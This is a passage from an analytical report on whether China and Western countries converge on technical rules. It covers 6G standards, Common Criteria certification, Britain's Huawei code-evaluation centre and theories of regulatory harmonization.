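There is a serious disagreement over the core network, which identifies customers and manages their connections. Báo Mới's *Tiêu chuẩn 6G toàn cầu trước nguy cơ chia rẽ*, which relays an analysis by the research firm Omdia, reports that a working group had narrowed the proposals to three designs in August 2026. The designs differ mainly in where they put AI functions and how phones exchange instructions with the network. Seventeen large operators have asked for a common design that would let them upgrade existing networks at a reasonable cost. The disagreement could produce incompatible systems, but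 such disputes are normal in 3GPP two years before a deadline, and operators have good commercial reasons to settle this one.

Governments are moving apart on 6G faster than engineers are. In July 2026 the United States announced a 6G partnership with 24 other countries, including Germany, Japan and Britain. By October it had 27 participants (Keith, 2026, *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment*). Members want common standards for equipment security and software, partly to give Western suppliers a market large enough to compete with Chinese ones. The partners do not have to use the same suppliers. A Chinese analyst quoted in the Global Times article *US' reported 6G 'small circle' unlikely to curb China's progress* called the plan another American attempt to contain China.

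The two countries also disagree about how to use the 6 GHz band. The United States wants to reserve all of it for Wi-Fi and similar uses, while China wants it for mobile networks, according to a former American official quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Pushes 6 GHz Wi-Fi Strategy Against China* (2026). Countries will negotiate such questions at an ITU conference in Shanghai in 2027. Using different frequencies would make some equipment more expensive, but it would do much less harm than using different radio standards, because phones already support many bands.

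*Will there be a 7G?* (2026) concludes that most of the divergence so far is in policies surrounding the standard, such as frequencies, security rules and trusted suppliers, and that 6G will probably remain based on 3GPP's work. That fits the evidence, but China could cope with a split more easily now than when it promoted TD-SCDMA. China has more than 40% of the world's 5G connections, according to GSMA figures that Global Times cites, and Huawei can supply most of a network itself. A separate Chinese standard would still hurt China's exports, but Western companies would also lose access to a very large market.

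## Security testing of a rival's equipment

A shared 5G standard lets a Huawei base station work with any company's phones, but it doesn't make the base station hard to break into. Governments considering Huawei equipment needed separate evidence about its security. They could use an international certificate or the results of an industry test scheme, or have their own experts read Huawei's software. Britain had experts read the software for a decade, but still ordered its operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks.

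### How Common Criteria certification works

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, from smart cards to routers. A laboratory checks the claims that the manufacturer has chosen to make about its product. The standard does not set one level of security that every product must reach.

1. The manufacturer writes a security target. This document states which parts of the product the laboratory will examine, what threats they face and how they resist them. For a firewall, it might claim that only an administrator with a password can change the settings, and assume that outsiders cannot touch the machine itself.
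2. The manufacturer can base the security target on a protection profile, a set of requirements that governments or groups of experts have written for a whole type of product.
3. The manufacturer chooses an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which determines how closely the laboratory looks. At EAL 2 the laboratory tests the product and studies an outline of its design. At EAL 4 it also reads some of the source code, the instructions that programmers write. At EAL 7 the evidence must include mathematical proofs about the design.
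4. A laboratory licensed by a national certification body carries out the evaluation.
5. The certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

India's Common Criteria certification scheme explains that a higher EAL means a laboratory has checked the manufacturer's claims more thoroughly, but does not necessarily mean better security. The claims themselves may be modest.

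Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. An earlier version of the arrangement let a member decline a certificate if national law required it. According to Administración Electrónica's *Settlement on the recognition of certificates of Common Criteria*, a Spanish government page, 26 countries ratified the current version in September 2014.

The 2014 version reduced what members have to accept. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by the German cybersecurity agency BSI, members recognize evaluations up to EAL 2 or those that follow a "collaborative" protection profile. Experts from several countries write these profiles together. The earlier version went up to EAL 4, but the United States argued that such evaluations were slow and that laboratories reached inconsistent results. Members therefore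 accept a foreign authority's decision, which is the highest of the four levels of acceptance, but mostly for lighter evaluations.

#### China's position

China adopted the Common Criteria text as a national standard, GB/T 18336, in 2001. It has not joined the recognition arrangement, and Chinese bodies certify products under their own rules. In 2008 China announced that 13 kinds of security product, including firewalls, would need a Chinese certificate to be sold there. Foreign companies feared they would have to reveal their source code. After the United States, the European Union and Japan objected, China limited the rule to government purchases.

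A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 goes further by requiring makers of important network equipment, such as certain routers, to have it tested or certified by a qualified Chinese body before they sell it in China. China and Western countries thus share much of the written standard but do not accept each other's results.

Each side has reason to distrust the institutions that run the other's certification. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, oversees the American scheme, and Spain's certification body belongs to its intelligence service. Western researchers have linked one of China's main evaluation centers to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency. A state that accepts a rival's certificate may be relying on an agency that would like the product to have a weakness.

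#### What a certificate for Huawei shows

In 2020 Spain's certification body issued an EAL 4 certificate, with some additional checks, for Huawei's 5G base station. The certificate shows that a laboratory examined one version of the product, confirmed the protections described in the security target and could not defeat them within the limits of the evaluation. It does not cover functions outside the security target or software that Huawei released later. It also cannot show whether Huawei would obey an order from the Chinese government to misuse its access to a foreign network.

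### The mobile industry's own tests

Mobile operators also wanted tests specific to network equipment. 3GPP, which writes the 5G standard, drew up the tests, and in 2019 the GSMA, the operators' trade association, launched a scheme to use them.

Under the scheme, independent auditors first check how a manufacturer develops its products, including whether it tracks code changes and fixes reported flaws. An accredited laboratory then checks the equipment for default passwords, unnecessary open connections and known flaws, and sends it badly formed messages to see whether it crashes.

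Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia all undergo the same tests, and customers in many countries can use one set of results. This makes level 3 possible, but each government still decides how much to rely on the results. Huawei announced in August 2020 that its main 5G products and its 4G base station had passed the tests.

The laboratory does not need to read the source code for these tests. But British specialists who read the code of Huawei's 4G base station found serious problems that testing from the outside could easily miss.

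### Britain's evaluation center for Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the center and paid for it, but the British government controlled which products it examined. Eric Priezkalns, a telecoms risk specialist who is critical of Huawei, argues that the company accepted this because it hoped to profit from becoming a dominant supplier to rich countries. In return, Britain got access to Huawei's source code.

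*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes how the government tried to keep the center independent of its owner. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and three recruits failed to get it in 2017. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers.

The oversight board began work in 2014. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. Members worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision in a dispute. The government paid for an annual audit in which the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

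The auditors found only minor problems. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC and the operators did. In 2020 it was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the center requested. The board was more concerned about a contractual matter that year, which had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the center examined.

HCSEC had only 38 staff at the end of 2018, yet it completed 39 product evaluations that year and 42 in 2019. The NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

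HCSEC normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of one nationally significant flaw so that Britain could protect its networks first. A manufacturer needs such details to repair its product, but its government might obtain them too. That risk grew in 2021, when China began requiring companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days of learning of them.

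### Matching the reviewed code to the deployed code

HCSEC's specialists read source code, but network equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Huawei compiled its binaries in China, so a favorable review in Banbury would have meant little if Huawei had compiled different code for the operators.

To check that the network was running the reviewed code, HCSEC could compile that code itself and compare the result with the binary in the network. The two did not have to be identical, since a binary may include the date it was compiled, but the specialists had to be able to explain every difference.

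HCSEC first tried to reproduce Huawei's binaries from source code in 2011, but failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it in 2017, but HCSEC still could not reproduce most of the binaries. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributes this to Huawei's disorderly build process. Huawei's systems still held leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code. HCSEC did match the binaries for one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with other software in the network.

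The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* states that HCSEC had matched eight product builds by the end of 2019. Huawei promised matching binaries for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating it as a special project for Britain rather than part of its normal process.

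A perfect match proves that the specialists read the right code, but that code may still be insecure. They also have to repeat the comparison whenever Huawei changes it. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, so HCSEC had to analyze all five. Huawei claimed that they belonged to a product line it sold worldwide, but the NCSC had no evidence of this and could not use other countries' analysis. Two governments can share the results of a software review only if they know they have bought the same software.

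### Defects in the code

In 2018 HCSEC compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The later version was supposed to include the company's security improvements. One check concerned OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption component. Each extra copy in a product makes it harder to maintain, because engineers have to find and update every copy when somebody discovers a flaw.

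| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies of OpenSSL | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |

Huawei had removed most of the duplicates, but the later version still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

Testers also checked how the software handled memory. Equipment copies each message it receives into a reserved space. If the space holds 64 characters and an attacker sends 100, an unsafe command copies all 100, and the last 36 overwrite whatever is stored next to the space. Attackers can sometimes use this to take control of the equipment. A safe command checks the size first, and Huawei's own rules required developers to use safe commands.

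HCSEC counted both kinds in the later version's software for a circuit board that handles messages from outside.

| Purpose of the command | Safe | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of data | over 5,000 | over 600 | 11% |
| Copying text | over 1,400 | over 400 | 22% |
| Formatting text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | 9% |

About one command in eight was unsafe. Some supposedly safe commands also gave no protection, because developers had set the size limit to the size of the incoming data, so the check could never fail. Elsewhere, developers had given an unsafe command a name that suggested it was safe. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

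In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to fixed-line networks, and operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action". Huawei repaired the flaws, but the repair added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defenses.

The NCSC attributed these defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. In a reply to the 2019 report, Huawei (2019) quoted its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, as claiming the report confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no "backdoors", or hidden ways in. That claim went too far, because the board had not certified that there were no backdoors and a deliberate weakness can look exactly like a careless one.

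### Why the board gave only limited assurance

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* judged that the risks from Huawei were sufficiently mitigated. From 2018, the board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage them in the long term.

The unmatched binaries were one reason, and another was an old operating system from an outside supplier that Huawei used in many circuit boards. The supplier planned to end normal support in 2020, but Huawei expected to sell or maintain some of the products for much longer. All programs on this system shared memory, so an attacker who broke into one could reach the rest. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected boards.

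The board also doubted that Huawei would write better software. British officials had asked the company in 2010 to keep proper track of its code and the tools used to compile it, but eight years later HCSEC still found poor tracking across its products. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering, but the NCSC saw only a proposed budget and no credible plan.

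Limited assurance was not advice to stop using Huawei. The NCSC still considered HCSEC the best way to manage the risk, because British specialists understood the installed equipment, though not new products, well enough to tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency.

### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, after two reports offering limited assurance, the British government decided that Huawei could still supply up to 35% of an operator's 5G radio network, though not the core network. In July it instead ordered operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that the two decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

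American sanctions on Huawei became stricter in those six months, while its code did not get much worse. Huawei was already on the Entity List, which restricted its access to American technology. In May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American tools, so Huawei would have to find other chips and redesign its products around them.

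The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* says the NCSC feared it could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products. HCSEC had already seen signs of this problem. In late 2019 it began examining products in which Huawei had replaced American parts, and it found that it would have to spend more effort on the hardware, which could have limited how many products it could check.

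As part of Huawei's British company, HCSEC was itself on the Entity List and had trouble obtaining some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei transferred the center to a new company that was not on the list. The NCSC thought the listing had probably also made it harder for Huawei to get support for the old operating system. American measures against Huawei therefore made equipment already in British networks harder to test and repair, much as export controls can make a Chinese nuclear plant harder to maintain.

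Politics also influenced the decision. The United States had pressed Britain to exclude Huawei, and nearly 40 members of Parliament from the governing party had rebelled over the issue in March. China's new security law for Hong Kong then damaged relations further. Huawei said the decision was about American trade policy, not security, and China's ambassador called it disappointing and wrong.

The test results are a poor explanation for the reversal. The oversight board had no input into the 2020 decisions, and it had already given its limited assurance when the government accepted Huawei in January. Ministers may still have welcomed a technical reason for a decision that had become politically attractive.

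### Did the testing fail?

Huawei argued that the discovery of so many flaws showed that the system was working properly. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) also called for higher common standards for security testing. The board agreed that the system was working, and it was clearly effective at finding flaws. In 2018, a small team reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators.

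Huawei and the operators made many repairs, but slowly. During 2020 they updated or replaced another 35% of the outdated circuit boards. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% outstanding. Huawei also repaired every flaw that HCSEC reported that year.

HCSEC was much less successful at changing how Huawei wrote software. The board saw no overall improvement in quality during 2020. British specialists could insist that Huawei fix a particular product in Britain, but had little power over the engineers in China who developed products for the whole world.

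The reports also could not show whether Huawei's competitors were better. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said publicly that Huawei's engineering was unusually poor, but nobody has published similar counts for Ericsson or Nokia. Huawei gave a foreign government access to its code, and its critics got precise figures to use against it. A company that expects the same treatment has a reason to keep its code closed.

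The testing had therefore done what it was designed to do. But the government could not use a review of existing code to predict which chips Huawei would be able to buy in three years, or what the Chinese government might one day order the company to do.

### Excluding laboratories

The United States has also withdrawn trust from Chinese laboratories that test ordinary electronics. The FCC's 2025 rule excludes laboratories because of their ownership or control. In April 2026 the FCC began the process of excluding laboratories in countries that deny reciprocal treatment, including China. The ownership rule had support from both parties. RCR Wireless reports that the FCC adopted it unanimously and that Jessica Rosenworcel, then the Democratic chairwoman, and Brendan Carr, a Republican who later succeeded her, had started the effort together.

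One of the excluded laboratories belongs to CAICT, the Chinese state institute. The FCC recognized it for two years in July 2024 but began proceedings against it in September 2025 (FCC, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by 'Foreign Adversary'* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew its recognition in February 2026, along with that of three other laboratories. One of the three was a joint venture between Germany's TÜV Rheinland and a Chinese state-owned inspection group, so having a respected Western partner did not satisfy the FCC.

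In June 2026 the FCC (2026) began proceedings against a laboratory for a different reason. It alleged that the laboratory had repeatedly and willfully provided false results, a charge that a laboratory can at least answer with its records.

The FCC has also created an incentive to test products in the United States or in certain partner economies, including those that have mutual recognition agreements with the United States. Under an order that the FCC (2026) described in May, products tested by laboratories in these places get a faster review. Mutual recognition agreements began mainly to spare companies from repeating tests, but the FCC now also uses them to help decide which laboratories to trust.

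### European rules on high-risk suppliers

European countries have focused on equipment suppliers. In 2020 the European Union adopted a 5G security toolbox, which advises governments to consider a supplier's links to a foreign state and the laws of its home country, and to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network. The toolbox is not binding, and governments have applied it unevenly. Sweden banned Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE from its 5G networks in 2020. Germany gave operators until the end of 2026 to remove the two companies' equipment from the core network, and until the end of 2029 to replace their management software in the rest of the network.

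In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would require high-risk suppliers to be removed from mobile networks. Huawei objected that the proposal would exclude companies based on their country of origin rather than on factual evidence and technical standards. China's government called it protectionist.

Huawei has a point about accidental flaws, because an attacker can exploit badly written software in a European base station as easily as in a Chinese one. Its argument is weaker against the fear of state pressure, because a 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Huawei says it has never received an order to spy on its customers and would refuse one, but no laboratory can test that promise.

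China has also excluded a foreign supplier on security grounds. In May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American chipmaker Micron. The regulator said a review had found serious security problems in Micron's products, but it did not publish the evidence.

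## Which conditions produced convergence

China and Western countries often agreed on written requirements, but neither side normally let a major new product into general use on the other's approval alone. Hungary's emergency authorization of Sinopharm's vaccine came closest to an exception. The table compares the seven cases on the four levels of acceptance, from shared terms and methods (level 1) to acceptance of a foreign authority's decision (level 4).

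| Case | Level reached | Who pressed for agreement | What they measured | Who could verify | As relations worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China in the ICH | 2, and 3 for foreign trial data in China | Chinese reformers, drug companies | Quality, safety and effect of drugs | Each regulator | China kept its elected seat |
| Chinese drug evidence in the US | 3, case by case | Companies seeking American sales | Trial results, records and factories | FDA inspectors, if China let them in | Lawmakers sought to exclude Chinese data |
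| WHO vaccine listing | 4, but only for travelers | Manufacturers, countries short of vaccine | Trial results and factories | WHO's reviewers and inspectors | China and the big Western regulators still did not authorize each other's vaccines for general use |
| Nuclear safety | 2 for much of China's program, 3 in joint design reviews | Regulators, and governments after Chernobyl | Reactor designs and regulators' work | National regulators, invited experts | Reviews continued, but the US restricted exports |
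| Aircraft | Largely 2, then 3 for new designs and 4 for minor changes | Manufacturers and aviation authorities | Designs, through analysis and test flights | The importing authority | Agreements survived, but the US briefly suspended engine exports |
| 5G standard | 2 | Equipment makers and network operators | Radio performance and compatibility | Any company with a suitable laboratory | Companies kept cooperating while governments banned Huawei equipment |
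| Equipment security | Partly 2, and 3 for ordinary electronics tested for the US | Huawei, operators, British officials | Software flaws, or basic product safety and radio performance | British specialists, accredited laboratories | Britain ordered Huawei out of 5G, and the US excluded Chinese laboratories |

Political scientists have several explanations for why countries' rules converge. Most come from studies of banking, trade and environmental rules among Western countries and their partners, so the seven cases are a useful test of them.

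### Incentives and spillovers

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, asks why financial regulators adopted common rules in some areas but not others. She assumes that one dominant financial center, mainly the United States, changes its rules for domestic reasons and won't change them back. The outcome then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the new rule, and whether the dominant country suffers if they don't.

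| | The dominant country suffers if others don't copy | The dominant country is barely affected |
|---|---|---|
| Others gain by copying | Market pressure spreads the rule, and an international body gives technical help (bank capital) | The rule spreads with little organization (accounting rules for share offerings) |
| Others don't gain by copying | The dominant country applies pressure, often through an international body (money laundering) | Differences remain (information sharing between securities regulators) |

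The rules on bank capital, the cushion a bank must hold against losses, illustrate the first combination. After the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a common way to calculate bank capital. Central bankers from the G-10, a group of rich countries, adopted similar guidelines in December 1987. Many developing countries then adopted the guidelines' 8% minimum, although nothing obliged them to. An Australian central banker explained that banks outside the system "risk being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions".

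Nuclear safety fits this combination well because fallout crosses borders, a regulator gains credibility by following international standards, and the IAEA mostly gives advice. The ICH also fits, because a Chinese company that follows ICH guidelines can use the same trials in several markets.

Equipment security is harder to explain. The United States believed that insecure Chinese equipment in allied networks would harm it, so Simmons's theory would predict American pressure for stricter common rules. Instead, the United States mostly pressed its allies to exclude the equipment. Simmons does allow for this, since a dominant country may act alone if it can easily block the harm. A government can keep out a base station or a batch of heparin much more easily than a banking panic or a radioactive cloud. Countries that import physical products can therefore exclude them instead of harmonizing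 rules, an option that bank regulators often lacked.

The assumption that one country dominates has held up less well. It fits the ICH, whose existing rules China adopted in 2017, but not the 5G standards, to which Huawei made more approved contributions than any Western company.

### Large markets and exporters

Daniel Drezner puts more weight on agreement between the largest markets. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007), he called a concert of great powers a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance. He meant the United States and the European Union, which then had the largest regulated markets. Such a concert would now have to include China.

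The 5G standard seems to contradict Drezner's theory, because companies finished it while the US government was restricting exports to Huawei. Drezner could answer that the government consented when it exempted standards work from those restrictions. But if tolerating an arrangement counts as joining a concert, almost any arrangement that survives will confirm the theory. Common Criteria is a clearer problem for the theory, because agreement between the largest markets was enough to give China, the United States and European countries a common text, but China and the Western members still don't accept each other's certificates. In a reply in Cato Unbound, Ann Florini said Drezner "badly overstates his case" by dismissing companies and civil society, though she found his point about the continuing importance of states useful.

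*Even Giants* (2005) argues that a large market gives a government more influence over international rules if the government also has the capacity to regulate. China's experience with drug regulation supports this. Its market was already very large in 2015, but its regulator had too few reviewers to handle its backlog. China won a seat on the ICH's Management Committee only after it had begun to fix that.

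Exporters can spread a rule even when governments don't negotiate. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, describe the "California effect", named after the state's strict environmental rules. Companies that want to sell in a large, strict market redesign their products to meet its rules. They then have a reason to ask their own government for the same rules, because these would let them make one version of the product and would burden local competitors that haven't adapted. Bradford (2014) similarly argues that market forces alone can turn European Union standards into global ones.

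Vogel and Kagan conclude that convergence is most likely when the rule concerns the product itself more than how the company makes it, the stricter market is relatively large, compliance costs little compared with the value of access to that market, and a country's main export market has much stricter rules than the country itself. The United States, for example, did not change its rules when Europe banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, because complying would have been expensive.

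The statistical evidence is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, note that earlier cross-country studies had found no consistent effect, perhaps because they counted trade in all goods with all partners. Perkins and Neumayer looked only at cars and car parts. They found that developing countries that exported these to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves, as did countries with more foreign investment in their car industries. This is good evidence of convergence for a product whose emissions every buyer can test at the exhaust pipe.

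Huawei's experience in Britain fits the distinction between products and production, because British specialists had more success getting the company to fix flaws than getting it to change how it wrote software. Drug factories are a partial exception. The FDA's manufacturing rules concern production, but many Chinese factories follow them because a bad inspection can keep their products out of the United States. A foreign production rule can therefore spread if the importing country can inspect how a product is made and refuse to let it in.

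The California effect only partly explains why China joined the ICH. Strong Chinese drug companies wanted to sell abroad, but exporters alone would not have produced that reform. China's leaders also wanted foreign medicines to reach Chinese patients sooner.

### Experts and standards bodies

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines an "epistemic community" as a network of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical goal. Governments turn to such experts for advice when they don't understand a problem well enough to know what they want. If the experts gain positions in ministries and international bodies, cooperation may continue even after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

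This theory fits the table's last column better than the others do. American and Russian regulators joined the same review team in China in 2025, and Chinese and American engineers are still working together on 6G. But it is hard to tell whether the experts persuaded their governments or the governments saw no harm in letting them meet. A good test would be a case in which leaders wanted to end cooperation and experts talked them out of it. The American exemption for standards work comes closest, but the companies that wanted it also had money at stake, and officials justified it as a way to protect American influence.

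Haas accepts that power limits what experts can do, citing a study of economic planning after the Second World War which found that experts could agree only on matters well away from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most later research focused narrowly on groups of scientists and often on single cases, so the idea has had few hard tests. The sintilimab decision shows another limit. The American advisers found the Chinese results convincing but still voted to ask for another trial, because they had to decide what American patients needed as well as whether the drug worked.

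Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied who has the most influence when private bodies write international standards. They surveyed more than 2,000 companies and held over 200 interviews about three such bodies. Two of these, ISO and the IEC, produce 85% of international standards for manufactured goods. According to their summary, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), a country's companies do best if they hear about new standards work early and present a shared position. European companies tend to win on product standards because their national and regional bodies are good at this, while American interests tend to win in finance.

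The 5G case supports the first half of that advice, since Huawei's heavy attendance at 3GPP meetings probably helped it win chairs. Speaking with one voice seems to matter less at 3GPP, since each company has its own vote. Most of the Chinese companies ended up backing the same channel code and still got only part of what they wanted. The theory is also little help in predicting whether rivals will agree at all. Companies that expect to lose may leave, as Intel threatened to do over China's Wi-Fi standard.

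### Testing the conditions one by one

These theories and the cases suggest seven conditions that might help rivals agree. A condition is not necessary if countries agreed without it, and not sufficient if they had it and still failed to agree.

#### Market access as a reward

Huawei opened its source code to British specialists because it hoped to sell to British operators. This is the clearest case of what a company will accept in return for market access. Nuclear reviews suggest that market access isn't a necessary condition, since China has invited IAEA reviewers since 2000 even though a good report gives it no right to sell a reactor to anyone.

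The reward also has to remain attainable. Once Britain had ordered Huawei out of 5G, the company could no longer win new 5G business there by improving its code. Similarly, if the United States excluded all Chinese trial data, Chinese drug companies would have less reason to run better trials for the American market.

#### Shared loss from accidents

Chernobyl is the best evidence for this condition, because it led Soviet and Western governments to agree on early warning within months.

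The 737 MAX crashes made other regulators less willing to rely on the FAA. The heparin contamination led to better tests that any laboratory could use, but also to an American inspection office in Beijing. Accidents therefore give countries a reason to share warnings and improve common methods, but can make them less willing to trust one another's decisions.

#### Stable measurement

Engineers at different companies who simulate the same 5G channel code under the same conditions should get the same result, so the companies could argue about which code to choose without having to trust one another's data. Security testing of Huawei's software in Britain was much harder because the software kept changing and differed between operators.

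Nuclear reviews are also evidence against this condition. No instrument measures whether a regulator is independent, yet the reviews have continued, probably because no other country has to license a reactor based on them.

Agreeing on measuring instruments before negotiating product rules can help regulators converge. The OECD's *Examples of mutual recognition agreements hosted by international organisations* describes an arrangement among national measurement institutes, which review one another's ability to calibrate instruments and publish the results in a database. A laboratory's thermometer can then be trusted abroad even if the two countries set different temperature limits for coffee pots.

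#### Verification without exposing secrets

5G is also the strongest evidence for this condition, because a company could test a published code without seeing a competitor's chips. The British center is evidence against it, because Huawei showed its source code to a foreign government under an arrangement that lasted a decade.

Other cases show a trade-off between secrecy and proof. China helps decide what nuclear reviewers see, which protects its secrets but makes their reports weaker evidence of safety. FDA inspectors want original trial records, which Chinese hospitals may hesitate to hand over because of data laws. If inspectors can't see secret information, the country relying on the inspection has to accept a weaker conclusion or find a test that doesn't require that information.

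#### A neutral forum

*Standards for Global Markets* (Buthe 2010) lists features that make standards bodies more legitimate, including expert working groups, several stages of review, and a large majority for final adoption. 3GPP has all of these, so Chinese companies could lose the argument over the main data channel and still have good reason to stay.

A neutral forum does not appear to be enough to produce convergence, since WHO's vaccine listings did not open China's market to BioNTech or Europe's to CoronaVac. It isn't always necessary either, because China and the United States negotiated their aircraft procedures directly.

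The companies in the channel-code dispute compromised because each wanted a single standard, and 3GPP gave them a fair way to divide it. Some writers credit the engineers more than the voting rules. Büthe's *Engineers as Visionaries?* quotes the historians Yates and Murphy, who see consensus standard-setting as having "a very different logic from either commerce or politics". The channel-code dispute doesn't fit that view well, since the companies had patents at stake and some switched sides within two months.

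#### Domestic reformers who want outside rules

China's drug reform is the strongest case, since its leaders already wanted faster approvals and the ICH had ready-made rules. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds a similar motive in poorer countries, where regulators and large banks adopt international rules partly to improve their reputation with foreign investors and regulators. China's nuclear regulator may have benefited in the same way when IAEA reviewers said it needed more staff.

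Aircraft certification is evidence that this condition is not sufficient. China wrote rules for large airplanes that closely resemble the American ones, but no Chinese jet airliner has an American or European certificate. Reformers can change their own country's rules much faster than they can earn a foreign regulator's confidence.

#### Separation from military advantage

Mobile networks can carry military and government communications, and a hostile state with access to them could use it for spying or sabotage. Britain had years of detailed test results when it removed Huawei, but they could not rule out that risk. This is the best evidence that military and intelligence concerns can override technical cooperation.

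Nuclear power suggests that rivals can cooperate on safety in an industry with military uses, as long as the information they exchange has none. American experts reviewed China's nuclear regulator even though the technology is related to nuclear weapons. This may have been possible because reviewers discuss staffing, laws and inspection practice, which would not help anyone build a weapon.

### Agreeing on rules and accepting results

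China and Western countries share many written requirements for drugs, reactors, aircraft, mobile networks and security evaluation. Full acceptance of a foreign authority's decision is much rarer and covers small matters, such as aircraft repairs, or temporary ones, such as travelers' vaccinations.

A government gives up relatively little control by adopting a common requirement, because if a Chinese laboratory applies it badly, an American regulator can still reject the result. A regulator that accepts the result has to know how the laboratory got it, and one that accepts another authority's whole decision also depends on that authority to keep monitoring the product afterwards.

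The OECD's *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* looks closely at the EU's internal market, the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and the 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU. All three are between close partners, so they may show how to run a mutual recognition agreement, but they offer little evidence about whether rivals could start one.

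Accepting foreign test results does not always require more trust than adopting common rules. The FCC long accepted Chinese laboratories' data on ordinary electronics without an agreement with China. The tests were cheap to repeat, and the FCC could withdraw its recognition. Acceptance becomes difficult when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, or when the importing country fears deliberate harm.

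### How much seven cases can prove

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but seven cases can show at most seven of them. The cases are also not fully independent. American export controls on China affected nuclear power, aircraft and telecoms within a few years of one another, so the similar outcomes in those three cases may have the same political cause.

The choice of cases also favors success. Simmons picked her four financial examples to cover different combinations of incentives, but the cases here are well known mostly because there was a council, treaty or testing program to study. Fields in which China and Western countries never tried to agree left much less evidence, though they might have shared several of the same conditions.

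China usually adopted rules that others had written. It joined the ICH 27 years after the organization was founded, and its aircraft rules closely follow American ones. 5G is the only case in which Chinese participants helped write a major standard from the start, and companies did most of that work. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a latecomer joins a system than of how two equally powerful governments might build one.

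Such systems also took a long time to build. 3GPP had existed for 18 years when its delegates chose the 5G channel codes, and the basic aviation treaty dates from 1944. Most of these systems were in place before relations between the United States and China deteriorated sharply in the late 2010s. They are therefore good evidence that technical cooperation can survive rivalry, but weaker evidence that rivals can start cooperating. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is an encouraging exception, though it only obliges countries to share information after an accident.

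### Which conditions look necessary

Each side probably needs its own practical reason to want common requirements. That reason was market access in medicines and fear of accidents in nuclear power, so neither motive is necessary by itself. China's Wi-Fi standard offered foreign manufacturers little except extra cost and risk, and they refused it. This condition warrants only moderate confidence, because it is easy to find a reason for an agreement after it has succeeded.

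There is stronger evidence that regulators accept important foreign results only if they can check them themselves or rely on someone they trust to check them. American drug inspectors, European test pilots and British reactor specialists all insisted on seeing evidence for themselves. They worked in different fields under different laws, so a single political dispute is unlikely to explain the pattern.

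Stable measurement is probably necessary before one country can rely on another's test results without repeating the test, although only the security case clearly shows what happens when the product keeps changing. It also seems necessary that the exchanged evidence gives neither side a military advantage, but confidence in this is low because nuclear reviews and reviews of Huawei's source code differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect.

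A neutral forum and domestic reformers help by making agreement faster and easier to defend at home. But there was no neutral forum for the aircraft procedures, and the 5G standard did not depend on domestic reformers.

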